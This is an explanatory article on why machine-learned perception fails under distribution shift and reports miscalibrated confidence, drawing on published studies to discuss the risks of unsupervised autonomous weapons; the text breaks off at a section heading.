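# Why AI systems fail in unexpected situations and misjudge their own grasp of them, and what this means for unsupervised weapons

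## Trained systems, unfamiliar situations and unsupervised weapons

In machine learning, engineers collect examples with the right answers attached and let an optimisation procedure adjust a program until its answers match, rather than writing out the rules for a task themselves. Most software that recognises objects in pictures is now made this way, including the software in self-driving cars, tools that read medical scans and some military drones. These systems work best in situations that resemble their examples. In other situations they can fail with no outward sign, because they return an answer to any input. A person in an unfamiliar place usually notices and slows down or asks someone. Whether a machine can do anything similar matters most where nobody is watching it and nobody can undo its mistakes, and weapons that pick their own targets are the clearest example.

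### From camera frame to action

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reduces any autonomous machine to three capabilities: sensing, deciding and acting. Engineers usually divide the process into more steps. Suppose a drone is flying over a country road and a truck comes into view.

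The drone's camera turns light into numbers. One high-definition colour frame is a grid of 1,920 by 1,080 points with three brightness values at each, about 6.2 million numbers in all, none of which identifies an object. For each frame, detection software picks out regions that probably contain an object. Classification software then scores each region for every label on a fixed list (truck, car, tank, person) and picks the label with the highest score. Tracking software matches the region to regions in earlier frames, linking separate detections into one truck heading north at 40 kilometres an hour. Prediction software extends that movement a few seconds into the future. Planning software scores each action the drone could take next against the goal and against drawbacks such as fuel use or the risk of collision, then sends the best one as commands to the motors or, in a weapon, to the warhead.

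Detection and classification are nearly always learned from examples today. Tracking and planning may be learned, hand-written or a mix of both, and some designs use a single network trained to turn video directly into steering commands.

In a chain like this, each stage treats the output of the one before it as correct, so an early error carries through to the later stages. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, describes how a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it began to brake too late. Vehicles and bicycles move differently, so when the label keeps changing, the later stages have no steady path to plan around.

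The later stages also fail on their own. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026), an engineer and former Navy pilot, sorted self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 by cause. Perception errors appeared to cause 60 per cent of them. In half of all the crashes, the car seemed to brake hard for an obstacle that was not there, and the driver behind ran into it; in another 10 per cent, the car missed an obstacle. A further 33 per cent happened when another road user did something unexpected and the car handled it badly. In the remaining 7 per cent, the car perceived the scene correctly but planned badly. The figure for false detections is the least certain, because Cummings infers it from the pattern of rear-end collisions and describes the false detections only as "possible".

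### What training promises

Write x for an input, such as the 6.2 million numbers of a frame, and y for the right answer to it. The program is a function f that takes x and returns a guess, f(x). A penalty L(f(x), y) is small when the guess is right and large when it is wrong. Given n examples, training adjusts f to make one quantity as small as possible:

average error = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

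The training examples come from certain cameras, places, seasons and enemies, in certain proportions. The training distribution is this range of situations together with their relative frequencies. It is usually written P(x, y), the probability of meeting input x with correct answer y.

To measure how well f performs, engineers hold back some examples from training and count the errors on those. If f gets 200 of 10,000 held-back images wrong, its error rate on them is 2 per cent. Ordinary sampling theory puts the long-run error rate, with 95 per cent confidence, between about 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. That range is narrow, which explains why test scores carry so much weight in the field. But the calculation holds only if later images come from the same distribution as the test images. It gives no estimate of the error rate on images from any other distribution.

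Because training works on an average, it can also leave serious weaknesses in familiar situations. If one example in a thousand shows a certain kind of scene, a system that gets every such scene wrong loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, which an engineer comparing two versions could easily overlook. Where there are no examples, the average does not constrain f at all. Two networks with identical test scores can give opposite answers there, depending on accidents of training and on any shortcuts they rely on. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A high confidence score does not show that the answer is right, because calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, can break down along with accuracy.

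### How the world can differ from the data

Distribution shift is any difference between P(x, y) in training and P(x, y) in use. This joint probability equals P(x) × P(y|x), how often an input turns up times what that input means. It also equals P(y) × P(x|y), how common a type of thing is times what things of that type look like. Any of these terms can differ between training and use.

The case people usually have in mind is changed appearance, which statisticians call covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y|x), stays the same. A tank in the desert is still a tank, but its surroundings have colours and textures that the training images lacked. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of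 a targeting model trained in forest that misidentifies vehicles in desert. For measured cases from medicine, the National Academies describe models that learned from the images of particular MRI scanners and lost accuracy on images from other machines, and systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease that did poorly on data from other hospitals. The mix of patients differs between hospitals along with the equipment and procedures, so even these cases are rarely pure covariate shift.

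Simmons-Edler and colleagues add a less obvious cause of the same problem. A weapon trained on many kinds of terrain might still do badly in the tropics if its engineers field-test it only in temperate Europe, because they see results only there and tune it a little further towards those conditions after each round of testing.

The frequency of each type of object can change even when the objects look exactly as before. Suppose a classifier recognises 95 per cent of military trucks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 98 per cent of its flags are correct. If it is then used over a road where one truck in a hundred is military, its two rates stay the same, but only about 32 per cent of its flags are correct, and the rest are civilian trucks. A pedestrian detector faces a similar change if its makers trained it on motorway footage, where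 people on foot hardly ever appear, and it then has to work outside a school.

Another kind of shift is changed meaning, where P(y|x) itself changes. In most of the United States a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in most of Europe that is illegal without a special signal, so the same view through the windscreen calls for different behaviour. On a battlefield, a column of pickup trucks that carried fighters in March may carry fleeing families in April. More data from before the change does not help, and may make the system more confident in the old answer. This shift is also the hardest for the system to detect, because the pixels can look just as they did in training.

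Finally, a thing may belong to a class that was not in the data. A classifier whose only labels are truck, car, tank and person will give a combine harvester one of those four. When rental electric scooters spread through cities in the late 2010s, systems encountered a new kind of road user that their makers had never collected examples of. Designers can add a label for "unknown", and the Uber car had something similar. But the planning software cannot predict from the label alone how the unknown thing will move.

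In practice these changes happen together. An army that moves from forest to desert meets new backgrounds, a different mix of traffic, unfamiliar local vehicles and new reasons for people to be on the road. The problem also extends beyond recognising objects. The National Academies describe a racing drone that learned to fly by trial and error and beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the course, human champions beat it easily, because what it had learned did not carry over.

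An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one of a kind that the training distribution contained rarely or not at all. The term covers both rare and new situations, which people often treat as the same, but the difference affects how engineers can fix the system. If a situation was rare in the data, they can collect more examples or give the existing ones more weight, and they can begin to measure the error. That measurement may be poor. For example, if a system handles three rare cases correctly, its true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 63 per cent. Engineers can't measure the error at all for a truly new situation, or collect examples of something they haven't thought of. The boundary between rare and new is blurry, because every frame is new when compared pixel by pixel, and only differences that change the output matter. Those differences are hard to guess in advance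 since, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note, performance can collapse over variations that a person would expect to be irrelevant.

Weather, geography and changing fashions in vehicles alter a system's inputs by accident. If one scene in a million defeats a detector, accidental failures will occur at roughly that rate. But an opponent can search for that scene and produce it at will, so a low average error rate offers little protection against someone who is choosing the inputs. The National Academies cite experiments from 2018 in which researchers put carefully designed stickers on stop signs and a vision model read them as speed-limit signs. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe other work in which researchers altered a picture of a lion in ways no human eye could detect, and the software labelled it a library.

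### Autonomous weapons and degrees of supervision

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words in Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023), which defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. Diplomats have converged on a similar definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts who negotiate on lethal autonomous weapon systems at the United Nations, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". According to a UN meeting transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

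A weapon still meets the draft's definition if a human has set the parameters of its targets. In a UN transcript from the end of the negotiations, the chair explains that a system counts if a human names a category of targets and the system itself works out which objects within it to attack. This matters in unfamiliar situations because a commander may order attacks on "armoured vehicles", but a classifier determines which objects are treated as armoured vehicles.

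Britain was stricter in 2017, when it reserved the term for systems capable of understanding "higher-level" intent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such demanding thresholds leave out most of the weapons now in use. They also report the complaint that the American wording is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, concludes that the term has no settled meaning. The American text may change, since CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

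Weapons also differ in what the human does while they operate. With a human "in the loop", the closest form of control, a person approves each attack. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous and allows the operator to choose either a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to qualify. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person monitors it and can veto an attack. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and its definition requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene.

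Weapons don't always fit neatly into one of these categories. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which is made by the American company Anduril and can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed the drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same hardware could fall into any of the three categories, depending on its settings and the orders of the unit flying it. Events can also change a weapon's category. In a scenario from the same analysis, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is not obvious that a human selected those targets.

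An article in War on the Rocks goes further and argues for dropping the "loop" vocabulary, because it implies continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons lack. The objection has some force, since nobody can call back an artillery shell. But a later human check is worth having when a weapon chooses where to strike after launch, which a shell does not do.

It is more useful to call a weapon unsupervised when no human can notice a mistake and stop it in time than to rely on its official label. By this standard, a weapon with a veto button may still be unsupervised if the radio link is down or the operator has two seconds to react. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that most weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were defensive systems under human supervision, and that militaries meant them to fire on their own only when there was too little time for a human to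 respond. Operators were therefore least able to use a veto when the weapons were firing on their own. Cummings says that weapons move too fast for meaningful human oversight, but that seems too sweeping for a drone that circles for half an hour before it dives. The number of machines matters there too, since the National Academies cite studies in which human monitoring broke down as people had to supervise more robots on more complex tasks.

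### Rules and learning

None of this requires machine learning. Boulanin and Verbruggen's simplest example of an automatic rule is a landmine that detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since around 1990, finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues class it with older weapons whose simple tracking functions behave predictably. These are rule-based systems, in which programmers wrote down the conditions for each action, whereas a learned system derives its conditions from examples.

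Rule-based weapons can do terrible things in situations their makers did not plan for. A mine triggered by weight does not distinguish a soldier from a farmer who weighs the same. But anyone who reads the rule can see that beforehand, and can say who is in danger and where the mine should not go. A neural network (the kind of learned program behind most modern image recognition) has no such rule to read. Millions of numerical settings together determine whether it labels a patch of pixels "truck" or "tank". Engineers find the boundary between those labels mostly by trying inputs, and they can only try the inputs they think of.

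Fewer weapons have this problem today than the public argument might suggest. Cummings wrote in February 2026 that the "vast majority" of AI in weapons systems was still rule-based, but noted significant efforts to bring in neural networks, including generative models like those that produce text and images. Cummings gives no count, and militaries disclose little about this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that weapons using learned models for targeting or coordination are already deployed around the world, and list about two dozen military systems from several countries. The two statements are compatible, since a list of examples doesn't show what proportion of weapons use learned models, and some of the listed systems are included for their command software or unmanned operation, with no public evidence that a neural network picks their targets.

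Weapons that combine learned target recognition with no human supervision are reportedly already in service. Just Security describes the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles in search of a target and then crashes into it) that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence says it is autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut off radio control.

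## Why learned perception fails on unfamiliar scenes

When several rules fit the training examples equally well, nothing in training favors the one that will still work in a new place. This causes many of the failures in learned perception, which can occur even with clean data, competent engineers and an excellent test score.

### Many rules, one score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-back data. Their simplest example has no images in it. In the standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch it, so infections grow exponentially:

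growth rate = β − 1/D

Case counts from those weeks determine the growth rate but not β or D. If the rate is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 with an infection that lasts ten days, or 0.7 with one that lasts two days, and both fit the early counts equally well. About 30 per cent of the population is ill at the peak with the ten-day infection, but under 5 per cent with the two-day one. Epidemiologists can't tell the two apart with more counts from the same weeks, so they use outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

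The same problem occurs in image networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines, among other things, a network's starting settings. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not usefully predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

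Two copies also gave different answers for the same picture about half the time on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, compared with a quarter of the time on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Similarly, ten versions of a system for diagnosing eye disease, again differing only by seed, varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

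Still, seeds account for only a small part of the drop. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, and the copies differed from one another by only a few. Underspecification explains those small differences, but something else must explain why all 50 copies did so badly.

### How a tank detector learns terrain

Learned perception fails on unfamiliar scenes in good part because networks trained on the same data tend to find the same shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. A network could solve the problem by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Theirs used position,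 and when position no longer indicated the answer, it did no better than guessing. Nothing in the pictures marked shape as the intended clue. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns in every part of a picture, could not have used position, so here the network's design determined which of the available clues it used.

The same thing happens with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that can label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Networks also rely heavily on surface texture, so they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues also explain why one pneumonia detector did poorly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on it, and then relied on how common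 pneumonia was there.

A made-up tank detector shows how ordinary training produces such a result. Suppose half of its training photographs contain a tank. Most of the tanks were photographed on the churned mud of a firing range, and most of the other pictures show farmland, so the ground alone gives the right answer 97 per cent of the time. The photographs are grainy, and the shape of the vehicle gives the right answer only 90 per cent of the time. If the two clues go wrong independently, the most accurate way to combine them is to add up their log odds, with a plus sign for evidence of a tank and a minus sign for evidence against:

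weight of shape = ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.2

weight of ground = ln(0.97 / 0.03) ≈ 3.5

Suppose a tank drives on to farmland. Its shape contributes +2.2 and the ground −3.5, for a total of −1.3, or about a 22 per cent probability of a tank, so the detector reports nothing. A tractor crossing the firing range gets +1.3, and the detector calls it a tank with 78 per cent confidence. This detector would miss every tank on farmland, because the ground always outweighs the shape. Yet it scores 97 per cent on held-back photographs from the original places, against 90 per cent for a detector that uses shape alone, so an engineer who goes by test scores will choose it.

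The weights in this calculation don't depend on the number of photographs, so a million pictures with the same link between tanks and mud would produce the same weights. More varied pictures would change them. If the ground gave the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, its weight would drop to 0.4 and shape would decide every case. Real networks don't separate their clues this neatly, but the arithmetic fits a warning from Geirhos and colleagues that shortcuts do not disappear simply because a dataset gets bigger.

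This example is not underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because the data favour the wrong rule and all 50 copies would learn it. Had the photographs been sharp enough for shape to give the right answer 97 per cent of the time as well, training would have favoured neither clue, and the one each copy learned might have depended on its seed. In such a tie, engineers can train several copies, test them on farmland and keep one that works. When the data favour the shortcut, there may be no good copy to keep, and the engineers need different photographs.

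Researchers have long told a similar story, the "tank legend", but the controlled experiments are better evidence. Geirhos and colleagues list the legend among the older names for the problem.

### New photographs, strange poses and altered pictures

Image classifiers can lose accuracy even on new photographs closely matched to the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. They took 10,000 new pictures from the same photo-sharing site, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave paid labellers the same instructions. Dozens of classifiers from about a decade of research lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set. The best one fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent.

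That result alarmed people, but it was partly an artefact. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias in how the new pictures had been matched to the old ones for quality. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost remained unexplained. The correction suggests that the classifiers handle new pictures better than the original result implied. It also gives a reason for caution about test scores, because a team trying hard to reproduce a dataset still made it several points harder without noticing.

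Rotating the object causes far more errors. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered pictures from detailed 3D models of 30 traffic objects, such as school buses and fire engines. A widely used Google classifier named 83 per cent correctly in ordinary views, so the renderings were realistic enough for it to recognise. When the researchers placed and rotated each object at random, the classifier was right 3.09 per cent of the time for the median object. Turning a correctly recognised object by 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to cause a mistake.

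The 3 per cent figure should be interpreted with care because it averages over every possible pose. Many of the objects were upside down, and many were far away and so appeared small, which alone makes recognition harder. A car camera would capture few of those views, but a drone would capture more, since it looks down on vehicles that may be tipped into a ditch. When the team added the strange poses to the training data, the network learned about those particular objects but still did not cope well with others of the same class.

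Alcorn and colleagues did not compare models with people, but Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) did in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They showed people and models 147 pictures of objects, upright or rotated, and offered two possible names for each, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Five strong vision networks averaged 99.6 per cent on upright objects and 67.1 per cent on rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.9 per cent on the rotated objects, while the best network, which had trained on 3.6 billion images, scored 70.1 per cent.

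The comparison was slightly unfair to the networks. The researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because they had fooled another network. On the rest, the five networks averaged 80 per cent, which is better but still well below the people's score.

When people saw a rotated object for 40 milliseconds, followed by a screen of visual noise, they scored 69.8 per cent, about the same as the networks. With 150 milliseconds, they scored 88.4 per cent. The brain evidently does further useful processing after the first glance, and the five networks, which make a single pass through each image, have no equivalent. Even when hurried, people made different mistakes from the networks. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people could tell from its overall structure that it wasn't one.

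*The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement in which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society urges Congress to restrict AI in defence, cites this study to support the claim that AI systems often have difficulty "correctly perceiving the world". That is a fair summary of the results for the five vision networks, but it leaves out Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model that handles text as well as images, which scored 97.7 per cent on the same rotated objects. Other general models of the time did much worse, and one scored below chance.

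People can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Geirhos and colleagues note that some shortcuts are patterns almost invisible to the human eye. Such a pattern can be a good predictor in the training data, so a network that uses it makes no error there. But anyone who changes the pattern can change the network's answer while the picture looks the same to a person, as with the lion that was classified as a library. In a simplified mathematical model of a neural network, D'Amour and colleagues found that, for a given trained network, they could choose a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but hardly affected a second network built with different random settings. The location of the weak spots therefore depends partly on chance in training, and an ordinary test on held-back data will not find them.

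### Is this failure inherent?

In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, written with military use in mind, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) compare training to drawing a curve through scattered points. Where the points are close together, the curve follows the truth. Across a wide gap, the network still produces a curve, but if the network is flexible, the curve can swing wildly between the points on either side. On their account, a model will not capture what is missing from its training data, and the resulting errors will often look senseless to a person.

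This is right as a claim about guarantees, because no finite set of examples determines the answer in a gap. The model's behaviour there depends on assumptions built into its design and training. But that is true of anything that learns. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart but were actually smelling the paint. Older, hand-written AI had a similar problem. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, point out that the expert systems of the 1980s were notorious for failing just outside their speciality, a property researchers call brittleness. So it is more useful to ask how wide the gaps are and how well a given system handles them, which researchers can measure.

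*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argues that accuracy falls gradually as inputs move away from the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of people. The word "brittle" may therefore be misleading, because it suggests sudden failure. Lohn also argues that even on familiar data, the best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong more than once in a hundred uses, a far higher failure rate than safety-critical industries normally certify.

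Several results suggest that better models are also sturdier ones. Recht and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on the old test set predicted its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly, along a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A model that improved from 70 to 80 per cent on the old pictures would improve slightly more on the new ones, from about 57.5 to 68.6 per cent. The ordinary scores of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did not predict their scores on distorted pictures, but those copies differed by only tenths of a point on the ordinary test, while the classifiers tested by Recht and colleagues differed by tens of points. A large lead on the ordinary test is therefore a useful guide to performance on unfamiliar pictures, but the test does not help a buyer choose between two finalists with nearly equal scores.

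Scale also helped in the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues. A larger network, first trained on 300 million images, beat ResNet-50 by about 10 points on ordinary photographs, 26 points on ObjectNet and 36 points on pixelated pictures. But retrained copies of the larger network still varied more on the distorted pictures than on the ordinary ones.

### Fewer surprises or better handling of them

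A model trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web has probably seen plenty of blurred and pixelated ones, so a good score on a test of blur may show only that blur is no longer new to it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a large public collection of web images and easily found examples like the distortions in the standard robustness test. For models trained on such data, the test therefore no longer measured how well they handle unfamiliar distortions.

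They therefore invented six distortions that rarely appear on the web. One rebuilt a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, while others cut it into bent vertical lines or covered it with stickers. They applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs in 16 broad categories, tested 58 models, and ran 11,400 trials with 19 people in a darkened laboratory. People had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, which addresses Ollikka and colleagues' complaint that earlier comparisons gave people only a fifth of a second.

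The best models matched or beat the best people. They were far ahead when stickers or geometric shapes covered part of the object, and about level on the mosaics, but people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been well ahead. This is the best evidence that large models have become better at handling unfamiliar input, and it counts against the strong claim that a model will lack whatever its data lacks.

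This result has limits. Li and colleagues compared the best person with the best model separately for each distortion, so the best model could differ from one distortion to the next, whereas a weapon is limited to the model installed on it. All six distortions change how a picture looks but not what its contents mean, so they don't test how a model handles a new type of vehicle or a familiar type that has changed hands. The models also made different mistakes from people, and Li and colleagues suspect that some of the models' success still came from using background pixels.

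One of Li and colleagues' side experiments bears on whether familiarity still matters. A large model trained on two billion web images was right 99.8 per cent of the time on undistorted pictures, but only about 57 per cent of the time on average across the six new distortions. After further training on 336,000 pictures with exactly those distortions, its average rose to about 88 per cent. The distorted pictures therefore still held most of the information needed, and some 30 of the 43 points lost came from the model never having met the distortions before. The retrained model probably found some shortcuts of its own, as Li and colleagues admit, so 30 points may overstate what a sound rule could recover. Even so, large models seem to meet fewer unfamiliar pictures and to handle them better, but unfamiliarity still lowers their accuracy a lot.

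The performance of the newest commercial models is harder to explain. Ollikka and colleagues could not say why Gemini did so well on rotated objects. It may have used the two names it was offered to reinterpret the image, as a person would, or it may have been trained on different data.

### Easy questions, answered every time

The strongest models of late 2026 can do research mathematics, so their remaining mistakes with pictures look odd. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in families of four that differ slightly in wording, names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

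The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right four times over, which means 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. Six correct answers out of six give 1. Five out of six give 5/15, or one third, so a single slip on one question removes two thirds of the family's score. By this stricter measure the top five averaged 86 per cent.

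The drop from 97 to 86 should be read with caution, because requiring 16 correct answers in a row raises any error rate. The human volunteers, who tried each question only once, scored 90.8 per cent, below the best models. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so its scores are weak evidence of everyday performance.

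The top models' mistakes are concentrated on particular questions. If they were scattered at random, a 97 per cent success rate would give a perfect run of 16 about 60 per cent of the time, and the top models did much better than that. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try. Given four tries, it was right at least once on 97.9 per cent of questions, so when it was wrong, it was nearly always wrong again. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models, made by three different companies, failed on the same version while having little trouble with the other three.

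This kind of mistake is worse for a machine that watches a scene through a camera, because software can smooth out random errors by combining many frames but cannot remove an error that recurs in every frame. Adding a second model from another manufacturer may not help either.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Models misjudged positions and directions, miscounted objects and made mistakes about things that were partly hidden. The figure is somewhat inflated because 58 per cent of the questions included an image. An AI model also sorted the errors, although a second one put the share at 72 per cent. Models also did worst on the visual questions, where people did best. When Kelly and colleagues let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its consistency score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench*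 (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also exposed consistent weaknesses in current models.

These results don't measure unfamiliarity directly. A picture of coffee mugs is ordinary, and nobody outside the companies knows which pictures the models trained on. But the exam results weaken the hope that scale has solved the problem, because a small change in layout that a person would barely notice still occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one.

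### The computer on board

A small drone cannot carry the hardware that runs these models, and where jamming cuts its radio link it cannot consult them from a distance. Whatever recognises the target has to fit on a computer limited by weight, power and heat. Kelly and colleagues' scores show how quickly consistency falls off even among commercial models in data centres:

| Model | Right on a single try | Whole family right, 16 answers in a row | The same, visual questions only |
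|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 26.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

The last three are their makers' small, fast models, and they are only an imperfect comparison for weapon software. A targeting network is probably even smaller, which may make it less capable. But it doesn't have to read neon signs or count mugs, and a small network that only has to find a few kinds of vehicle can be very good at it.

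ResNet-50 is closer to what a small computer can run, but networks of its class did poorly in the older experiments. It fell to 19.7 per cent on pixelated pictures, compared with 55.5 per cent for the larger network. Li and colleagues also found that the gap between people and older models such as ResNet was particularly wide on the mosaics, vertical lines and digital glitches.

Engineers can pass on some of the benefit by training a small network to imitate a large one, or by using the large one to label far more varied pictures than people could. They can also train the small network on every kind of distortion they expect, and the further training in the LAION-C experiment suggests that this works well for those distortions. But the small network learns to imitate the large one only on the pictures its makers supply, so the large one's good behaviour may not carry over to scenes they did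 not think of. Militaries publish too little about the networks on their weapons for outsiders to check whether it does.

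## Why a system can be confident and wrong

A wrong label does less harm if it comes with a low confidence score, because the planning software can then wait, take another look or call a person. But on unfamiliar scenes, wrong labels often come with high scores, partly because of how classifiers calculate confidence.

### From scores to percentages

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each label, and that number can be positive or negative. Most classifiers turn these scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. If z₁ to z_K are the scores for K labels, then

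probability of label k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to one. The largest of the resulting probabilities is the classifier's confidence.

A drone whose only labels are truck, car, tank and person might film a combine harvester and give those labels scores of 2, 0.5, 4 and −1. Softmax turns the scores into 11.5 per cent truck, 2.6 per cent car, 85.3 per cent tank and 0.6 per cent person. The four have to add up to 100, so nothing is left over for "none of these". The 85 per cent is at best the chance that the object is a tank, given that it is one of the four and looks the way such objects looked in training. An operator who sees the figure will probably take it to mean more than that.

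Softmax percentages also depend only on the differences between scores. If every score were 10 points lower (−8, −9.5, −6 and −11), the percentages would be the same, so a classifier can have weak evidence for all its labels and still report 85 per cent. Some detectors instead give each label its own yes-or-no probability, which allows all four to be low. But training on trucks, cars, tanks and people does not guarantee low values for a harvester.

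### Measuring the gap

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(the label is right, given confidence p) = p

Of 100 labels with 80 per cent confidence, 80 should be right. To measure how far a real classifier falls short, engineers sort its answers into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

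ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, a system might answer 1,000 questions. On 600 of them, its average confidence is 95 per cent and it is right 90 per cent of the time, a gap of 5 percentage points. On the other 400, its average confidence is 70 per cent and it is right 60 per cent of the time, a gap of 10 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

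Guo and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) of 16.5 points in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, compared with 4.9 for a much older five-layer design. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence had risen further than its accuracy. The researchers suggest that the training penalty, usually −ln(probability of the right label), is a cause. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can still lower the penalty by raising its confidence in them from 0.9 to 0.999. In one training run, the error on test pictures fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the probabilities got worse.

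A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. On a road where one truck in a hundred is military, a program that reports "1 per cent military" for every truck is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator distinguish military trucks from civilian ones. ECE is also an average over a set of test pictures, so it measures calibration only for situations like the ones in that set.

### A missile detector at a new angle

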